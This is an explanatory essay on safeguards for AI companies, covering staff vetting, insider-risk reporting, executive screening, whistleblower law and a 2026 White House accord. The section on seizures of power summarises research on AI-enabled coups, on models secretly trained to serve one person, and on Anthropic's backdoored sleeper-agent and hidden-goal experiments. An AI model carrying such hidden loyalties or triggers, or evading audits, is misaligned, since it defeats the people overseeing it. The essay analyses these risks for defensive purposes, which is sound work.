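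Jes Staley, by contrast, had worked in banking for more than thirty years when he became chief executive of Barclays in 2015. In 2016 he tried to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticising a banker the company had recently hired. The regulators fined him £642,430 for this in 2018 but let him stay in his job. He left the bank in 2021. In 2023 one of the regulators decided to ban him from senior posts in finance because he had approved a letter that misled it about his friendship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A tribunal upheld the ban in 2025. The regulators had far more power to investigate him than an AI company's board has to investigate a candidate, yet he had run one of Britain's largest banks for almost six years before the ban.

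## Vetting and safeguards proposed for AI companies

Security specialists have begun to adapt these government methods for AI companies. Their plans are most detailed for staff who could steal model weights, and much less detailed for the people who run the companies.

### Five levels for staff

In 2024 the RAND Corporation defined five levels of security for AI companies. A company at the first level can stop amateurs, and one at the fifth could plausibly stop the world's best intelligence agencies. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted voluntary requirements for the fifth level in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, with advice from security staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere.

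The draft standard assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, up to $1 billion and several years to work. Such an attacker could recruit, plant or threaten an employee. Under the standard, a company therefore gives every job a "sensitivity level" from 1 to 5, based on how much access it gives to the most capable models and to critical security systems. Level 1 is for ordinary corporate access and level 5 is for the custodians of model weights. A companion document defines the levels in between.

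| Level | Checks | Monitoring | Rules for the employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Disclosure form and basic checks, repeated every 18 months at level 1 | Periodic criminal checks and account audits | Keep secrets and accept monitoring |
| 3 | Deeper and more frequent | Closer | Also report foreign contacts and limit second jobs |
| 4 | Also interviews with the employee and with referees | Closer still | Also give notice of travel and accept that some actions need a second person |
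| 5 | The same, repeated every 13 months | Intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems | Also follow special rules for custodians and restrictions after leaving |

The disclosure form is a private version of the questionnaire for security clearances. Only level 5 staff may go without an escort into the rooms that house protected models, and at least two of them must be there at all times. A level 5 custodian must also take part in any operation on the weights that needs two people's approval.

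The interval between checks is only five months shorter at level 5 than at level 1, so the extra protection comes mostly from the monitoring and the second person. That is sensible, since most known insiders turned against their organisations after joining.

The levels depend on access rather than authority, so a chief executive without access to the weights could hold a low level while choosing the people who guard them. The company's own security chief also certifies that its secure rooms meet the standard. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether such self-certification is worth much compared with certification by a government.

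Companies may not reach this level soon. The task force behind the standard wants them to be able to do so by 2028 or 2029, but *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it takes at least five years and needs government help. A speaker in *Security*, an undated talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most leading companies were around the second or third level.

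Guarding the weights also doesn't protect a company's knowledge of how to train a model. A company can keep its weights on a few computers, but this knowledge is spread across code, messages and people's memories, and RAND considers it far harder to contain. Requiring a second person to sign off can't stop a researcher from remembering an idea and taking it to a rival.

### What a company can't find out alone

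Ordinary commercial background checks cover little more than criminal records and past jobs. Gekker and colleagues want governments to extend parts of the security clearance system to AI companies, so that investigators could also examine debts, foreign contacts and travel. Lying to a government investigator can be a crime, whereas someone who lies on a company's form usually risks only losing the job.

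They give two examples of the threat. North Korean operatives have used stolen identities to get remote jobs at American technology companies, and a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, was convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI secrets for China's benefit. Better checks before hiring could well have caught the North Koreans, but they would probably have missed Ding, who joined Google in 2019 and didn't start copying files until 2022.

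Gekker and colleagues consulted more than 20 experts, who ranked better background checks tenth among the most cost-effective priorities but outside the top ten for importance.

State law also limits how a company can vet candidates on its own. In California, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate must explain the inquiry, get written consent and let the candidate ask for a copy of the report. Access to the report protects candidates from false rumours, but it would also show a foreign agent what the investigators knew. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) suggests that the government could keep the sensitive findings and send the company only a recommendation. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to offer willing AI companies help with security, including vetting.

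Under that arrangement, nobody could check the government's advice. A researcher who lost a job over a secret recommendation might get neither the written reasons nor the appeal that contractors get when they lose a clearance. The government has retaliated unlawfully against Anthropic, so the risk of abuse is real. Companies could insist that an independent panel with access to the evidence hear appeals.

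Foreign staff would have the most to lose. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone. Its foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the order on 30 June.

Just Security proposes a less blunt approach, based on rules for military technology. Most foreign employees would need only a check of their immigration status and official blacklists. Those who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities would also answer questions about regular travel to certain countries, and about business ties and continuing contacts there. The few who could move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would go through something close to a security clearance. This approach judges people by their ties and conduct, though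 a researcher with parents in China would still have more to explain than one whose parents live in the United States.

### Reporting insider risk

Companies use their most capable models internally for weeks or months before the public sees them. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, want companies to report regularly on the risk that staff will misuse or steal these models. They divide the evidence as a detective might:

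- *Means* covers how much more harm an employee could do with the internal model than with public ones.
- *Motive* covers background checks, breaches of security rules, and how many people the company has flagged as a concern.
- *Opportunity* covers how many people have each kind of access, including access to versions with fewer safety filters, and how the company monitors them.

Thieves could use such details as a guide, so this part of the report would go to regulators in confidence.

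The number of people with access to unfiltered models is the most useful figure here, because a regulator can compare it across companies and ask why one needs ten times as many as another. The number of flagged employees is harder to interpret. Delaney and colleagues treat a low number as a good sign if the vetting is thorough, but a low number can also result from people not reporting what they know, as when missile officers in Montana kept quiet about cheating.

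The law requires less than these proposals. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make developers of the most advanced models publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using the models internally. Neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan, so a company can comply by publishing and following a weak one.

The European Union's code of practice is more specific. Companies that sign it promise to protect unreleased models against insiders, partly by running background checks on employees and contractors who could read or alter the weights. They also describe their security measures to the European AI Office, the regulator that supervises them. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

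Companies have disclosed a few measures of their own. In May 2025, Anthropic said that access to its model weights required a second person's authorisation, and that it limited how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights. That July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had added fingerprint scans and restricted which employees could discuss sensitive projects. These measures would stop a careless or impulsive thief. But in a February 2026 risk report that Delaney and colleagues quote, Anthropic said it could not yet defend against "sophisticated insiders", which would need "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

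Regulators are supposed to judge whether such measures are enough. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that reports are of little use if regulators lack the expertise to assess them, and most people with that expertise work for the companies.

### Checking directors and executives

In the spring of 2023, Jonas Schuett and colleagues at the research organisation GovAI asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 possible safety practices, and 51 replied. One practice was "rigorous background checks" before a company appoints directors, senior executives or key employees.

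Most respondents agreed with this, as they did with nearly everything on the list. The average answer across all 50 practices fell between "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree". Such broad agreement is weak evidence for any one practice, because respondents could approve of background checks without giving up anything else. The survey also predates the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman, and it didn't settle what a check should cover or who should see the result.

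A background check addresses the simplest failure, when the people making an appointment don't know something that others do. For example, it could have tested the unverified story about Altman's earlier job. An outside firm could interview people who had worked under a candidate and report to the independent directors, or at Anthropic to the trustees. If the firm reported to the chief executive instead, he could learn damaging things about the directors who are supposed to supervise him.

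*Reducing Long-Term Risks from Malevolent Actors* (2020), by David Althaus and Tobias Baumann, went much further and proposed research into tests that organisations could use to detect psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism and sadism when filling positions of great power. Althaus and Baumann had in mind dictators such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao, and were concerned that people who combine these traits might do lasting damage if they controlled a very powerful technology.

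The main difficulty, as Althaus and Baumann recognized, is that the most dangerous candidates are clever and patient enough to give the right answers on any questionnaire. They therefore wanted tests that are hard to manipulate, perhaps based on the body's or brain's responses. Nobody has shown that such a test can identify a malevolent executive. Ratings by former colleagues are more practical, though colleagues may rate a charming candidate too highly and a strict but honest one too harshly.

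A mediocre test for malevolence could be useless for screening thousands of employees but still worth using to fill a board seat, where errors matter less. Suppose one of ten finalists is malevolent, and a hypothetical test catches 80% of malevolent people and wrongly flags 10% of others. On average, it would flag 0.8 malevolent finalists and 0.9 others. Rejecting everyone flagged would cut the chance of randomly appointing a malevolent person from 10% to about 2.4%. The board would also lose about one good finalist, which it could usually accept.

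Testing applicants would not screen founders, because they don't apply for the job. A board could test a sitting founder only if it were prepared to act on the result, and at Meta and Alphabet the founders control who sits on the board.

The most serious objection to screening for malevolence is that it could be misused. A faction that wanted to remove a rival could demand a test, choose a friendly examiner and leak the score. Soviet authorities abused psychiatry in a similar way, using diagnoses to lock up dissidents. American law already limits such tests. An employer can't require a medical examination before offering someone a job, and in 2005 a federal appeals court held that a personality test designed to help diagnose mental illness counted as one. If companies did screen for malevolence, independent examiners would need to choose the test in advance and apply it to every candidate,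 and no single score should decide the outcome.

### Safeguards against a seizure of power

Screening can fail, and some leaders may change after they pass it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider what happens if someone in charge of very capable AI tries to take control of a country. A coup has usually required many people, such as soldiers and officials, to cooperate, and it can be stopped if enough of them refuse. A leader whose AI systems could do these people's work would no longer need their consent.

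Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of state or company could replace people with AI systems that obey only him. Someone could secretly train models to keep serving him after other organisations adopt them. Or a small group could have sole use of models that are far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

No one has attempted such a coup, so the argument is a forecast, and it depends on AI becoming able to replace most of the people involved. Replacing people with AI could concentrate power in the same way inside a company much sooner. If AI systems did most of the research, a walkout like the one OpenAI's employees threatened in 2023 would matter less, and whoever controlled the computers would have the stronger position.

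The main proposals deal with different failures:

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Who could enforce it | Who checks the enforcers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several people must approve unrestricted use of the best models | One person misuses them | The security team, through access software | The board and outside auditors |
| Outsiders can inspect records of internal use | A small group acts together and hides it | Auditors or a regulator | Courts and a second auditor |
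| Independent tests for secret loyalties | Someone trains a model to serve him | Testers who did not train it | Other testers with the same access |
| A right to remove leaders | A leader ignores every other limit | Directors or trustees | Whoever can replace them |
| Internal audit | Managers hide problems from the board | Auditors employed by the company | The board and outside reviewers |

Approval by several people works best if software enforces it, because a junior engineer may not dare to refuse a founder. The guidance behind the SL5 standard also suggests rotating the people who approve requests, which makes it harder for two of them to conspire. Someone still has to maintain the software, so changes to it also need a second person's approval.

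Davidson and colleagues also recommend giving several independent groups access to the best models, so that no one group gains an overwhelming advantage. This conflicts with security specialists' advice to give as few people as possible access to the weights. Letting outsiders use a model through a monitored connection, but not copy it, would partly resolve the conflict.

Records help only if the people they cover can't edit them or search them for signs that they are under suspicion. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, ran such searches in the bureau's records. A company could send copies of its records to an outside auditor as it creates them. But thousands of AI agents produce far more text than people can read, so the auditor would need an AI model to search it, and that model should not come from the company being audited.

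Hidden instructions have already caused small problems. In February 2025 users discovered that xAI had told its chatbot, Grok, to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI said an employee had changed the instructions without approval. Three months later Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed another unauthorised change and promised to publish Grok's instructions and review future changes before they took effect.

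Both changes were written instructions, and users noticed them quickly. A loyalty trained into the weights could be much harder to find. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

In another experiment, in 2025, Anthropic gave four teams a model with a hidden goal and asked them to find the goal. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Four teams are too few to show how often audits work, and the hidden goal was not loyalty to a person. But outside testers have a much harder task if a company only lets them chat with its model.

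Removal rights are the last resort, and the events at OpenAI showed how they can fail. A board could make its removal right easier to use by agreeing on a successor in advance, preparing an explanation it can share with staff, and guaranteeing that employees' share sales will go ahead whoever is in charge. As AI systems take over more of the work, directors would also need to know that the company's computers would immediately stop accepting a dismissed chief executive's commands, so someone else would have to control the master passwords.

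Schuett has argued that AI companies need an internal audit team to check whether their risk management works. The team reports to the board instead of the managers it inspects. Directors who meet a few times a year can't do this checking themselves. The team's members would have to understand the research, and they would probably still own shares in the company. The team would also be useless if the board ignored its findings.

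These safeguards would matter more if AI projects merged. In 2024, Hadshar and Davidson tentatively opposed a single Western project to build artificial general intelligence because it would have no domestic rivals with similar models to notice or resist an abuse. A single project could, however, be easier to guard and might face less pressure to race. A government that ran the project would also be regulating itself, so legislators and courts would need their own technical experts.

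### Trusts, fixed sales and delayed pay

Financial safeguards deal with a more ordinary failure, in which an honest person underestimates a danger because the truth would be expensive.

The best-known remedy for officials' conflicts of interest is a blind trust, in which an independent trustee trades the owner's investments without telling her what she owns. This works poorly for someone whose whole fortune is in one company. She knows what the trust holds until the trustee sells her shares, so the protection comes mostly from the sale. Federal officials who must sell investments to avoid a conflict of interest can postpone the tax on their gains by reinvesting in approved funds or government bonds. Staff at AI companies can't postpone the tax this way unless Congress changes the law.

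American rules make directors and executives wait at least 90 days between adopting a fixed schedule for selling shares and making the first sale. Most other employees must wait at least 30 days. But an executive who learns good news can usually cancel the remaining sales and keep her shares. A company could close this loophole by allowing cancellation only in an emergency, with an outside trustee deciding what counts as one.

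Delayed pay is meant to deter people from hiding a problem and leaving before anyone finds it. British regulators make senior bankers wait years for part of their bonuses, although they shortened the wait in 2025. Companies listed in the United States must already take back some executive pay that was based on financial results if the company later corrects its accounts. Under that rule, a chief executive who hid a dangerous flaw in a model could keep all of their pay as long as the accounts were right.

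The form of the delayed pay matters, since company shares raise the cost of honesty as well as the cost of a cover-up. Suppose an employee has $10 million and knows of a flaw. As in the earlier example, the share price falls 5% if she discloses it and 30% if it comes out later. She could instead hold $8 million in a broad fund of her own and $2 million in a similar fund that she forfeits if she is found to have hidden a serious danger:

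| | Cost of disclosing | Average cost of hiding, if the chance of discovery is 1 in 4 | Average cost of hiding, if it is 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million in company shares | $500,000 | $750,000 | $300,000 |
| $8 million in her own fund, $2 million forfeitable | nothing | $500,000 | $200,000 |

With shares, she saves money by staying silent when discovery is unlikely. With the forfeitable fund, disclosure is always cheaper.

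The fund would be dangerous if the company controlled it. OpenAI's threat to cancel former employees' equity kept them from criticising the company, and a manager could use a forfeitable fund in the same way by accusing a critic of having hidden something. An outside arbitrator would have to decide such cases, and the company would have to pay the arbitrator in a way that didn't depend on the result.

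### Protection for people who object

All these safeguards depend on someone reporting a problem. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter asking AI companies for a "right to warn". They wanted an end to agreements not to criticise the company, an anonymous way to raise concerns with directors and regulators, and protection for people who went public after other channels had failed.

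California granted part of this in SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. A developer of the most advanced models may not use a contract to stop certain employees from reporting a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act, or punish them for doing so. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial danger of a catastrophe, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. Employees can sue over retaliation. If they show that the report contributed to it, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

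Large developers must also provide a channel for anonymous reports. Each month they must tell anyone who has filed a report what they are doing about it, and each quarter they must brief directors and officers. If a report accuses a director or officer, the company need not show it to that person, which can keep an accused chief executive from supervising the investigation.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found evidence of such a risk would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mostly covers suspected breaches of law, and a model can be dangerous without breaking any law. SB 53 also doesn't protect someone who takes a warning straight to a journalist.

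SB 53 also does not make up for lost wealth. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report securities fraud between 10% and 30% of what it collects in large cases. SB 53 offers no such reward, and its fines reach at most $1 million per violation. Even a 30% share of the largest fine would be $300,000, less than the $500,000 that an employee with $10 million in shares would lose if the price fell 5%. For rich employees, protection from being fired may matter less than being able to sell their shares early.

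The attorney general enforces most of the law and must publish an anonymized summary of the reports each year from 2027. Voters can replace an attorney general who ignores warnings if the summary is detailed enough for them to find out.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the newest set of promises, an accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX). It covers internal controls, a team to monitor them, outside audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and leaves room for later legislation.

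The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form a team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

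The accord addresses the danger that nobody outside a company's management checks its safety claims. Several signatories already had some of these arrangements. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, which is more than the accord requires. The accord could change more at Meta and SpaceX, but their founders can choose the directors who will sit on the independent committee.

Only public embarrassment and the prospect of a law hold the companies to these promises. The government could also use its contracts as leverage, though it would then be both a major customer and the judge of whether its suppliers were safe.

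The companies will choose and pay their auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. The experiment with accountants described earlier suggests that this can sway even professionals. Qualified AI auditors are also few and closely connected to their clients. *AI Security Priorities*, which calls for better audits of AI companies, was written partly by three employees of Irregular, a firm that sells such audits. They disclosed this, and RAND arranged an independent review of the paper.

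After Arthur Andersen collapsed, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit public companies and to punish bad work. No equivalent exists for AI auditors. When a public company changes auditors, it must also announce the change within four business days, disclose recent disagreements with the old firm, and ask that firm to state publicly whether it agrees with the company's disclosure. AI companies could adopt the same disclosure rule for their safety auditors without waiting for Congress, which would make it harder to quietly dismiss an auditor for finding a problem.
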